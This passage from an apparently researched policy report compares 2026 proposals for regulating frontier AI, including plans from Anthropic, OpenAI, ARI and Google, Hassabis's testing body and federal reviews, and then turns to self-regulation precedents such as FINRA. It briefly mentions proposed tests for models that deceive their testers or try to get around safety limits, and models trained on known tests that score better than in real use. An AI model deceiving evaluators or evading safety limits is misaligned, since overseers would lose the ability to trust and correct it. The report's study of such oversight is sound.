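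His model, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), can keep a new airliner from carrying passengers and can ground one already in service. It grounded Boeing's 737 MAX for 20 months after two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. Before the crashes, the FAA had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and its power to stop the plane did not help while it relied on Boeing to tell it when to use that power.

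Anthropic's framework is less firm than Amodei's essay. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that Amodei wanted a federal agency able to block a release from the first day. The framework says that policymakers "could begin with a lighter-touch model" and then lists options. In one of them, an agency would read the published reports and look for specific violations:

- a missing report or evaluation;
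- an evaluator who was unqualified or had a conflict of interest;
- an evaluator who had too little time or access;
- a finding, by the developer or the evaluator, that the model posed a significant risk of catastrophe despite its safeguards.

The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing further models until the company fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, limits on a model already in use. Anthropic also offers Congress ways to restrict the agency. One would make it go to court for every penalty, and another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. Under the second, the agency could do nothing about a model that both the developer and its evaluator judged safe, even if its own scientists disagreed, whereas the FAA does not have to defer to outsiders in that way.

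Anthropic has reason to be cautious. At the time, it was fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted as a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Axios also reported that officials had intervened twice that summer to restrict or delay frontier models, first Anthropic's and then OpenAI's. ARI complains that the administration was intervening under "unspecified criteria". A statute could limit such ad hoc interventions as well as give the government a new power.

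ARI proposes a short emergency order that only senior officials named in the law could issue. The order could halt development, in-house use or public release. To extend it beyond 72 hours, the government would need a court's approval, which would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Outside emergencies, further work would stop during a dispute about whether a safeguard was adequate, whereas OpenAI's plan would let the developer continue. ARI sets no deadline for settling these disputes, so a slow regulator could delay a safe and useful model for months.

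### A floor that companies cannot lower

Both companies would require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, as California already does. Neither would let the government decide how demanding that framework must be. Anthropic's draft lists what the framework should describe, such as the tests and the procedure for changing the framework, but leaves the content to the developer. The closest the draft comes to a general safety limit is the optional power to act against a model that poses a significant risk.

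ARI would have a regulator set minimum standards for every framework and revise them on a fixed cycle. Developers could contribute evidence but would not write the standards. New standards could use different methods but could never allow a smaller margin of safety than the previous ones. Under such a law, Anthropic could still have rewritten its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, but the new version would have had to meet the federal minimum. ARI also separates two questions that OpenAI's yearly audit combines. Private examiners might one day judge whether a company follows its framework, but only the government could judge whether the framework is good enough.

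ARI gives automated AI research extra attention in its plan because such research could make any standard out of date before the next revision. Developers would file confidential reports every quarter, much as listed companies report to the SEC. They would state how much of their computing power went to research that AI did on its own, and what share of the results a person had checked. After a sudden change, they would have to file a new report within four business days.

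OpenAI also treats the same subject as urgent, but would require developers to share only "appropriate" measurements. CAISI would develop the methods with the companies it was measuring. Khan considers this the most lasting source of industry influence in the plan, because whoever defines the measurement also defines what counts as dangerous.

ARI's regime would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Having to renew it would give lawmakers a reason to correct its mistakes, but the industry could also use the nine years to weaken support for renewal.

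### Penalties and state laws

Anthropic proposes tougher penalties than OpenAI does. It would tie fines to global revenue so that they grow with the company, whereas California's maximum fine is small for a company with billions in revenue. Anthropic would also make it illegal to mislead the government about safety tests. OpenAI says only that breaches should have consequences. Both companies reject blanket protection from lawsuits. Khan points out that OpenAI does not say what standard of care a developer would owe, or who could sue.

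OpenAI calls its approach to state law "reverse federalism", in which states first develop similar rules, Congress then adopts them for the whole country, and the federal law replaces the state laws on the same risks. OpenAI would base the federal law on California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. It calls these laws a foundation to build on, so it is not asking for the weakest rules available. A single national law would also spare developers from following several slightly different ones.

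Congress could pre-empt state laws in a single vote, but CAISI would need years to develop its tests and certify assessors. Khan warns that if pre-emption took effect first, a working law such as SB 53 would disappear before its replacement could function. OpenAI says that pre-emption should come with the full federal framework "in place". A bill would have to define when the framework is in place and what counts as the "same" risk, or companies and states would spend years arguing about both in court.

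Anthropic set a higher bar, telling Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal one, as Reuters' *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws* (2026) reported on 10 June. Under its framework, the federal law would have to match or exceed the strongest measures in the company's own plan, and courts should resolve any ambiguity in favour of the states. The later draft bill angered critics partly because of this earlier position, and Cimino's reply to them essentially restated it.

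ARI would let a company satisfy a state rule by meeting a federal rule that covered the same conduct and was at least as protective. States could still set tougher rules, so a developer might face many different ones, which OpenAI wants to prevent.

### How lawmakers and critics responded

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had already released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Like OpenAI's plan, it would require incidents to be reported. Khan calculates that it implies about $100 million a year for CAISI. She doubts that agreement on reporting will settle much. Congress passed a law on reporting cyberattacks in 2022, and four years later officials had still not decided which incidents it covered.

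The Trump administration was divided. According to Axios, some officials rejected an "FDA for AI" in public but admitted in private that they could not leave the industry alone. Axios also reported that critics feared regulatory capture, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams that a certification system would require. In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, the blogger thezvi took a "glass half full" view, although he thought OpenAI had not been fully open about the scale of the problem.

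OpenAI answers the charge of self-interest in the plan itself, which states that elected governments, not companies, must decide the rules. Khan replies that a legislature that merely ratifies a company's text would not meet that principle, and that Congress needs experts who can develop policy independently. In July, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, defended reverse federalism again. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presents the state laws as groundwork for a global framework under American leadership. Amodei responded to public hostility by rejecting the idea, common in the industry, that AI merely needs better marketing. He wrote that people worry because they correctly see that the risks are real.

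### Offers to the rest of the world

OpenAI began making international proposals before it published its federal plan. On 13 May, hours before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that the company would support a global AI body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* adds that he compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which sets nuclear safety standards. However, that agency belongs to the United Nations system and no single country leads it, so China might not join a body led by the United States.

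Altman developed the idea in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) reported that his forum would set standards, assess risks and make AI available to countries and companies that followed the rules. Access to the best models could be a strong incentive to comply, and it would also bring customers to the companies that sell those models. In September OpenAI asked Washington to work through CAISI and with other countries on technical standards, including some for self-improving AI. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asked whether Beijing would trust the United States to define them.

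Amodei would begin with a coalition of democracies that shared chips among themselves and denied them to adversaries, including China. Other countries could join later if they met the coalition's standards. OpenAI's June plan would invite China to help govern AI, but like Amodei's proposal, it would also try to limit China's ability to build the technology, through stronger export controls.

The executives made their case at the G7 summit in Evian, France, on 17 June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. He developed the idea into a detailed plan in July. Amodei urged governments to "resist the temptation to splinter", and Altman told them, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine."

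Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) advised governments to accept the offer only if government and civil society helped write the standards and compliance was mandatory. The think tank, which discloses that Google and Meta are among its donors, also wanted the standards to cover how companies treat competitors, such as whether they give other developers access to computing power. It argued that a purely technical standard would solve the companies' problem of conflicting national rules and let governments appear to act.

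Brookings pointed to two precedents in finance. The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 founded in 1989, writes standards against money laundering and can blacklist countries that ignore them. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee agreed on how much capital banks must hold, and national regulators made those requirements binding.

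## Google's plan for an industry-funded regulator of frontier AI

Google would leave most of the rule-writing to its proposed industry-funded regulator, the FARO, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic asked Congress to write the main safety duties into law. Google proposed the FARO in its June 2026 white paper, and Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published a stricter version in July. By then the Treasury had helped prepare a similar plan for the White House.

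### How the FARO would work

A company would become a member once it had developed a frontier model. Google suggests starting with models that took 10²⁶ operations to train, the figure ARI also uses, although Google considers any such count a poor measure of danger. Either the FARO or the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, would soon replace the count with a test of whether a model could meaningfully help with cyberattacks or give expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the FARO wrote that test, an industry-funded body would decide which companies it had to regulate. The test omits loss of control over AI systems, which OpenAI, Anthropic and ARI all cover in their plans.

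Independent directors and industry representatives would share the board, but Google does not say in what proportion, so industry could hold a majority. By contrast, Thomas notes that the SEC requires a majority of FINRA's board to come from outside the industry. Google wants the FARO's board to weigh safety against "the need for bold innovation and speed to market in a global race". In *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, the media scholar Gregory Gondwe (2026) objects that a regulator must be able to delay a model when the evidence is incomplete, and that companies can portray caution as a threat to the country if speed is also part of the regulator's mission.

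Google names the Commerce, Treasury and Energy departments as possible supervisors, and says that industry-funded regulators of this kind operate under an agency's "ultimate veto". A veto lets an agency strike down a bad rule, but the agency can't add a missing one unless Congress also gives it the power to write rules itself, as the SEC can. It is unclear from Google's list of precedents how much control the regulator would have over AI companies. The list includes FINRA, but also the American Medical Association, which doctors need not join. State medical boards, not the association, license and discipline doctors.

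Each developer would publish its own safety framework and could hire an independent auditor once a year to check that it had followed it, which Google calls a procedural audit. If a framework promised two weeks of biological-weapons tests before every release, the auditor would look for evidence that the tests took place. An auditor would assess whether two weeks was long enough, or whether the model was safe, only in a substantive audit, which compares a model with an outside standard. Google says developers could face substantive audits in the longer term, after the FARO has adopted standards, but it gives no date. Until then, a company could pass by following a weak framework, as it can under California's law.

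Between audits, a developer would itself attest to the FARO, before releasing a materially new model, that it had followed its framework and applied appropriate testing standards. A company might release four such models in a year before an auditor examined any of them. Google says the FARO would enforce standards, but the paper doesn't specify any fines or explicitly give the FARO the power to hold back a model.

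### What the audits would keep from view

Google attaches three protections to the audits. All three have a legitimate purpose, but they also reduce what people outside the company can learn.

Auditors would work from predefined, standardized sets of documents, such as model cards, which are a developer's own summaries of a model's abilities and test results. This makes audits of different companies easier to compare and limits how much secret material an auditor could leak or lose. But an auditor limited to these documents could not follow up on signs of a problem. The set would probably not include an engineer's email warning that a test was rushed, or the raw records of a failed test. Financial auditors can ask for any record they think relevant, and they often write to a client's bank to confirm a balance rather than rely on the client's figure. METR likewise needed non-public material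 to judge Anthropic's argument about automated research.

The second protection lets the company respond to the findings and propose a plan for fixing the problems before the auditor finalizes the report. Auditors in many fields show their clients a draft because it catches factual mistakes and gets problems fixed sooner. But the final report may then leave out problems the company has already fixed. Suppose an auditor discovers in March that a company released a model in January without finishing its tests. The company completes them in April, and the report in May records that the tests are complete. The FARO might never learn that the public had used an inadequately tested model for three months. Google could prevent this by requiring the final report to list every finding, including those the company has already fixed.

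Finally, auditors would submit their reports to the FARO in confidence. Some secrecy is necessary, because a report describing an unrepaired weakness in a model's safeguards would help an attacker. But Google's rule covers the whole of every report, so the public could read a company's framework but not find out whether the company had followed it. Outsiders also could not judge whether the FARO was strict, because they would not know which failings it had overlooked. Gondwe proposes public summaries of the findings, with narrow exceptions for security risks and trade secrets, which would protect most of what Google has reason to keep secret.

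### Hassabis's stricter version

Hassabis's personal manifesto, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, called on 14 July 2026 for a US "Standards Body" modelled on FINRA. It does not mention the FARO. The main difference between the two proposals is that the Standards Body would test the models themselves, whereas the FARO would begin by having auditors read documents about them.

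Developers would share their most advanced models with the body for up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, a column for Fortune, described the period as "at least" 30 days. That would be a much stronger requirement, because under Hassabis's wording 30 days is the maximum, and a company could hand over a model a few days before launch.

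To decide membership, Hassabis would also replace the count of training operations with scores on the body's benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Models that scored above certain thresholds would be "Frontier-class". The rule would cover foreign models and open models, which anyone can download, but exempt weaker models from start-ups and universities.

The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological threats and other high-risk fields. They would also look for signs that a model was deceiving its testers or trying to get around its safety limits, which Google's paper leaves out. At first the body would design its tests in consultation with the developers. Later it would write "held-out" tests that developers never see, because a developer can train a model, deliberately or not, on material that resembles a known test, and the model then does better on the test than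 in real use.

If the dangers became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. Hassabis does not say who would decide this, or what would happen to a company that refused. A slowdown would tend to keep the developers in the same order as when it began, so the leading company might favour one that its rivals opposed. A board would therefore be badly placed to decide if those companies had votes on it.

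Hassabis gave more detail about the board in an interview reported in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*. Most members would be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science. The industry, the government and open-source developers would also have seats. He hoped the body would be operating before the end of 2026.

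Altman and Elon Musk called the plan thoughtful, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it, according to Kahn. Even David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump who has generally opposed technology regulation, preferred it to direct government regulation. Kahn thought the plan was politically astute because the administration had repeatedly rejected licensing and the companies would pay for the tests. Carmi Levy, an independent technology analyst, called the plan self-serving.

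### Improvised federal reviews

The US government had already begun to review frontier models when Hassabis published his essay. According to the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, three days before it appeared there. The White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical order in late May, as Lennett reported in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026).

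Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of a model's cyber abilities to decide whether it counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, its developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Those partners would use their early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The arrangement is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize a licence or any other compulsory approval for new models.

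The May draft would have allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, told others that Sacks had persuaded Trump to drop that draft in a last-minute call, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. The same article reports that Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then persuaded Trump to sign a slimmer version. Bessent told senators the day after the signing that only the deadline for setting up a cybersecurity clearinghouse had changed. Senator Mark Warner, who had seen a draft, called the order "watered-down", according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026), and BGR's comparison supports his description.

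Later that month the government abandoned the voluntary approach in Anthropic's case. It used export controls, which restrict foreigners' access to sensitive technology, to bar foreign nationals from the company's best models. Anthropic temporarily disabled two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return with no established procedure to follow. Hoping to avoid the same treatment, OpenAI agreed to launch GPT-5.6 only to partners the government had vetted. It released the model to the public in July after tests with the Commerce Department. Both companies considered the government's demands excessive, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), which reprints a Bloomberg report.

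These episodes gave developers a commercial reason to want regulation. A company can plan a launch around a 30-day review, but not around an order that may arrive overnight and last indefinitely. Hassabis called the action against Anthropic "a bit of a wake-up call", but the action cannot have been his original motive, because he had spent months building support for his plan before he published it. A public agency with clear powers and deadlines could also provide predictable rules, so the companies' complaint does not show that the industry should help run the regulator.

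### The Frontier Model Forum as a starting point

The industry already has an organization that could grow into a FARO. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. It publishes guidance on testing and safety frameworks, and its members agreed in 2025 to share information about threats and weaknesses in their models. Thomas calls it a "proto-SRO", or early self-regulatory organization. He writes that by April 2026 every major frontier developer except Musk's xAI belonged to it.

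The forum cannot compel a developer to join, and no government agency supervises it. Google would use the forum's guidelines as one source for the FARO's rules but does not suggest turning the forum into the regulator. Thomas, by contrast, proposes that Congress create a new supervising agency, require the largest developers to join the forum, and let the agency recognize it as their self-regulatory organization.

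He gives a step-by-step example of how it could work, which Google's paper does not. If a model scores above a set level on one of the forum's tests for biological danger, its developer must run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results are inadequate, the developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. If it releases the model anyway, the forum can suspend the model and impose a fine with the force of federal law. If the forum fails to act, the supervising agency could go to court itself, provided Congress had given it that power.

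Building on the forum would save time, but the new regulator would begin with staff, habits and guidance that come from the companies it regulates. Thomas would give every member a seat on the board. He expects about a dozen members, so an independent majority would need at least 13 more directors. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms and depends little on any one of them, but a body of 12 could find it hard to resist a large developer's threat to leave or withhold cooperation. Thomas acknowledges this problem and asks for strong whistleblower protection and an agency willing to intervene. He also sees an advantage in the small number, since officials could watch a dozen companies much more closely than the SEC can watch thousands.

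### Whether a private regulator would work better

Google argues that a private body could act faster than a government agency, draw on more expertise, pay its staff better and help rivals coordinate. In July the Council on Foreign Relations raised five questions about how to design such bodies, covering measurement, access and talent, national security, independence, and legitimacy. Two of the three authors had been senior AI officials, one at the NSA and the other at the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

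Finance offers good support for the claim that an industry-funded regulator could act quickly. Minor changes to FINRA's rules take effect as soon as it publishes them, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse them. Larger revisions often take a few months. An AI regulator with the same procedure could replace an outdated test almost at once.

But the regulator would still need to know what to replace the test with. The Council paper argues that there is no settled science of measuring frontier models. Models soon score so highly on benchmarks that the results no longer distinguish between them, and testers often do not report how uncertain their results are. A developer may also change a model after it has passed. Hassabis would update the tests perhaps every quarter, which helps with the benchmarks but not the other two problems. A fast procedure can also let the regulator loosen a rule as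 quickly as tighten one, so the supervising agency would have to watch closely.

**Expertise.** The Council paper agrees with Google that people who can test frontier models well are scarce and increasingly work for private companies. Politics has also disrupted federal staffing. In July the director of CAISI, the government's testing office, resigned after about three months. According to Kahn, the administration had replaced its original choice for the job because he had once worked for Anthropic. A private body might be better protected from these disputes.

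Skilled examiners can do little, however, if companies decide what the examiners see. According to the Council proposal, companies now grant access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. Auditors under the FARO would face a similar problem because they would work from predefined documents. Hassabis's plan would give the body the models themselves, and companies could no longer refuse once the tests became compulsory.

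Wider access would make the regulator a target for spies, because it would hold unreleased models from every leading developer. The regulator might also discover abilities that the government considered secret, a problem FINRA's examiners have never faced. Google suggests security clearances for the FARO's staff, which would let them work with classified information but wouldn't settle how close the body should be to the intelligence agencies. The Council's analysis warns that a regulator too close to those agencies could become an arm of them without their usual safeguards. But dangerous abilities may go unexamined if the regulator is too cautious about secret findings.

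**Pay.** Google is right that a private body could pay market salaries. FINRA lives on fees from the industry and has a budget of $1.3 billion, nearly as much as the SEC has. But companies need not control the money they contribute. Gondwe would have the law require the contributions and an independent administrator manage them. The Council's proposal would go further and bar AI companies from funding decisions about what "safe" and "tested" mean, though they could pay for shared testing equipment. It compares companies that fund their own evaluators to bond issuers that paid for their own credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

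An independent majority on the board would help, but people who understand frontier AI and have no ties to its developers are hard to find. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning, the technique behind today's models, Geoffrey Hinton later left Google after about ten years there, and Yann LeCun spent more than a decade at Meta. Independence would therefore require rules about shareholdings, consulting fees and recent employment, as well as a majority of seats. Thomas proposes that the companies lend the regulator staff to help write its audit rules, which would bring in expertise but make independence harder. Gondwe wants limits on movement between the regulator and the companies.

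A private regulator might do the most good by helping rival developers act together. Competition discourages each developer from delaying a model for more tests, and developers that agree to wait risk breaking antitrust law. Thomas argues that a statute could solve both problems by requiring every leading developer to join the regulator and letting them set common safety rules.

Hassabis's voluntary stage would not have this advantage. A company that refused the review could release its model weeks earlier than a rival that accepted it, which would put the most careful developers at a disadvantage. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, accepted the pragmatic reasons for starting this way, but said that "we absolutely need a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system and called for independent audits of whether companies met the standards, according to Kahn. Hassabis does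 not offer such a roadmap. His condition is that the tests be effective and robust, but he does not say who would decide whether they were, and a company that had done badly could always argue that they were not. A law could meet Bengio's demand by making the tests compulsory on a fixed date unless the supervising agency postponed it and published its reasons.

Even compulsory membership would have limits. Barring an open model from the US market would not remove the copies people have already downloaded. Hassabis told Axios that within 18 months, open models could have dangerous cyber, biological and nuclear abilities, beyond any government's control. Kahn adds that a foreign government could build a model for its own armed forces and never try to sell it in the US.

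### Which harms the regulator would count

Gondwe objects to the plan's boundaries as well as its procedures. The existing laws that Google relies on for harms outside the FARO's remit usually require a specific act, an identifiable victim and someone responsible. Gondwe gives the example of a local newspaper whose reporting appears in summaries by search engines and chatbots. Readers stop visiting its website and its advertising income falls, but the newspaper may have nobody to sue if no one has clearly copied an article.

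For everyday uses of AI, Google supports new federal rules on children's chatbots, including a ban on game-like rewards that encourage unhealthy use, and would require hidden marks that identify AI-generated images. These measures address specific problems that people already recognise. But Google's plan includes no new institution, with expertise comparable to the frontier regulator's, to look for harms that build up gradually across many companies and decisions. Congress could fill this gap by giving another agency the staff and the duty to study such harms.

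The boundaries would matter abroad too, because Google wants other countries to accept the FARO's verification of a model without repeating the checks. A government in East Africa might then allow a chatbot because it had passed American tests for weapons and hacking, even though nobody had checked whether it gave safe medical advice in Swahili. Gondwe argues that such countries should help write the standards from the beginning. The Council's authors doubt that even close allies would accept an American body funded by industry as the judge of international standards. They also expect the public to distrust a regulator that measures only what companies and security agencies fear and doesn't examine effects on jobs, privacy and inequality.

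### The Treasury's proposal and how it stalled

The plan that Bessent helped develop would have created an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. When Bloomberg described it on 17 July, Wiles was reviewing it and Trump had not seen it. Its supporters hoped to satisfy both banks worried about AI-driven cyberattacks and developers frustrated by the government's inconsistency. The plan would have given both industries a larger role in setting safety standards. Officials had not made clear who would fund the regulator, what tests it would use or how the SEC would oversee AI companies.

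Kahn explains the choice of the SEC by calling it the only federal agency with explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organizations, but Congress gave the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission similar authority over the electricity grid's standards body in 2005. The SEC's authority concerns securities markets, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law before an SEC-supervised body could punish an AI developer for releasing an unsafe model.

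Administration officials circulated a draft executive order that called for a self-regulatory organization for developers of the most advanced models, but it had stalled by late August, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. In September, the Hindustan Times article, which carried reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*, said that Zuckerberg, Musk and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had stalled a plan for an industry-funded regulator by raising their concerns with Trump. Musk had praised Hassabis's framework only two months earlier. He may have objected to the details of the administration's plan, but executives' public praise was a poor guide to what they would support in private.

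The White House then turned to the voluntary Accord that six companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes this as a move in the opposite direction from the June order on government access. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission and is a vice chair of the administration's AI task force, has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that form a "moat" against competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). The task force is studying how existing liability law applies to AI companies. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that when the task force met the signatories on 3 December, they set dates for hiring auditors and convening board committees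 inside each company. The White House did not announce an industry-wide regulator.

A new Congress could revive the idea in January. After November's elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That is short of the two-thirds of votes in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto, so any bill would need Trump's signature or considerable Republican support. Democrats may also decide against this model. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that oversees the SEC, has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the brokerage firms that fund it.

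## How industry-run oversight has worked in finance, chemicals, nuclear power and social media

Brokerage firms, chemical makers, nuclear utilities and Meta have all run part of their own oversight. The nuclear industry's body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), works alongside a public agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The table compares these arrangements on the report's five questions. The column for Responsible Care, the chemical industry's code, covers its first decade or so, before it required outside certification.

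| | FINRA | Responsible Care | INPO | Meta's Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes the rules | FINRA, under SEC review | The trade association | INPO, on top of the NRC's legal minimum | Meta |
| Who checks | FINRA's examiners | Each company checks itself | INPO staff and engineers from other utilities | The board, a few posts at a time |
| Who pays | Member firms | Member firms | The utilities | Meta, through a trust |
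| Who sees the findings | The public sees formal penalties | The association | The plant's owner, and in confidence its insurer and the NRC | The public |
| Who can punish | FINRA and the SEC | In practice, nobody | The insurer through its prices; the NRC can close a plant | The board can reverse a decision on a post |

### Stockbrokers

FINRA writes and enforces rules of conduct for more than 3,200 brokerage firms and 630,000 registered people, by its own count. It employs about 4,200 people, slightly more than the SEC, according to the Washington Examiner's *The fifth branch of government needs to go*.

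Public governors hold a narrow majority on FINRA's board, with 12 of its 23 seats. The industry holds ten and the chief executive holds one. Public governors cannot have a material business relationship with a brokerage firm. Member firms elect seven of the industry governors, and the board appoints the other three and all the public governors, so neither the SEC nor investors choose the people who represent the public. The public governors include a former finance chief of the investment bank Piper Sandler, a retired technology chief of Morgan Stanley and two former heads of the SEC's trading division. The Council on Foreign Relations warns of "composition drift," in which public members' conflicts of interest change over time and the board's attention moves away from the public.

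The SEC gained more control over brokers' self-regulation because self-regulation kept falling short. According to the Cato Institute, Congress responded to these shortcomings in 1975 by expanding the SEC's power to review disciplinary decisions, change self-regulatory bodies' rules and write rules of its own.

That power mattered in the 1990s. In 1994 the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz noticed that dealers in many leading Nasdaq stocks almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. FINRA's predecessor was supposed to police those dealers, and in 1996 the SEC censured it for failing to do so. The predecessor agreed to give at least half its board seats to people from outside the industry and to spend an extra $100 million on enforcement over five years. The public majority on FINRA's board, which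 its defenders now cite, therefore owes much to a scandal that outsiders uncovered.

FINRA can end careers and close firms. According to the yearly figures in its *Key Statistics*, it expelled 19 firms and barred 1,102 people in total between 2020 and 2024. ThinkAdvisor (2026) reported that the law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, down from 552 the year before, while fines rose from $59 million to $75 million. Without a single $26 million fine against the trading app Robinhood, fines would have fallen by 15 per cent, according to Chief Investment Officer's *FINRA Enforcement Cases Fell in 2025, While Settlement Volume Rose*. InvestmentNews reported in *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* that the restitution FINRA ordered for customers fell by 35 per cent, to about $15 million.

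Fewer cases could mean that brokers are behaving better or that the regulator has become more lenient. FINRA points out that the count of formal actions excludes the many investigations it settles informally. But Kahn reports that Brad Bennett, FINRA's former enforcement chief, believes some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply.

Research on brokers' later conduct is better evidence of whether discipline works. Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru studied the records of US financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7 per cent had a history of misconduct. Those advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of that group were working in the industry again within a year. The researchers could do this study because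 FINRA publishes advisers' records in its BrokerCheck database.

### The label that no firm received

The SEC's *Order Approving a Proposed Rule Change* (2021) allows FINRA to designate a firm as "restricted" if its disciplinary record is far worse than those of other firms its size. FINRA can make a restricted firm set aside money that it cannot freely spend, which could cover awards to customers it has wronged. Since June 2023, FINRA has also been able to show the label on BrokerCheck.

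Nine months later, SLCG Economic Consulting searched the records of nearly 3,400 active firms and found no label on any of them, according to *Despite Rule Change, Finra's BrokerCheck Tags No Restricted Firms* (Rozen, 2024). SLCG thought at least 13 firms should have one, based on public information about complaints, regulatory actions and brokers who had come from expelled firms. SLCG has an interest of its own, since it often testifies for investors in lawsuits against brokers.

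A FINRA spokesperson replied that the evaluation was still under way. FINRA had already explained that it wanted a slow process with several steps because the label could drive a firm out of business, a risk it acknowledged in a letter to the SEC (FINRA, 2022). The rule may also have deterred firms without FINRA labeling any of them. In 2022 FINRA gave firms near the limit 30 days to dismiss brokers with bad records, and lawyers for brokerages said their clients had done all they could to stay clear of the limit. That would be a success for deterrence unless the dismissed brokers moved to other firms, as many did in the study by Egan and his colleagues.

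The rule also hardly affected Wall Street's largest firms. When FINRA applied its preliminary criteria to 2019 data, 45 firms met them, of which 40 were small and none was large. Strict treatment of marginal members doesn't show how a self-regulator would treat the members it depends on, and an AI self-regulator would depend on nearly all of its members.

### Alpine's challenge

Alpine Securities, a broker in Salt Lake City, went to court to challenge a private body's right to use such powers. In 2022, a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' funds and traded without permission. It ordered the firm to pay more than $2.3 million in restitution, stop the conduct and leave the industry. Alpine sued FINRA that October. In 2023, FINRA tried to expel Alpine through a fast-track procedure after determining that the firm had violated the cease-and-desist order more than 35,000 times.

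In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The Yale Journal on Regulation explains that the court treated expulsion differently from other penalties because it forces a firm to close, which a later review cannot reverse. The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's broader case in June 2025, leaving FINRA's structure intact but still open to future challenges, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). FINRA changed its rules to allow SEC review before an expulsion takes effect.

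District Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of Alpine's suit against FINRA in 2026. She reasoned that FINRA, though private, is subordinate to the SEC "at every turn", according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

An industry-funded AI regulator would therefore need an agency above it for legal reasons as well as to keep it honest. By the appeals court's reasoning, the regulator could probably delay a model's release for a month on its own, since the company could still release it later. A permanent ban that put a developer out of business would be much more vulnerable in court if no public official had reviewed it first.

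Steele, a former assistant secretary of the Treasury, warns against an AI regime that locks in a few established companies and their investors at the public's expense. The 2008 financial crisis supports his argument that self-regulation cannot replace public oversight. FINRA's examiners mostly watched how brokers dealt with customers, but the danger had built up in the investment banks' parent companies. The SEC supervised those companies under a programme they could leave. Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, closed the programme in September 2008 and admitted that "voluntary regulation does not work".

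### Chemicals

In December 1984, gas leaked from a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. The main American chemical trade association launched an environmental code called Responsible Care in 1989 in response to the industry's poor public image (Lenox 2004, *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*). Jennifer Nash observes that such codes appeared only in industries the public saw as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe.

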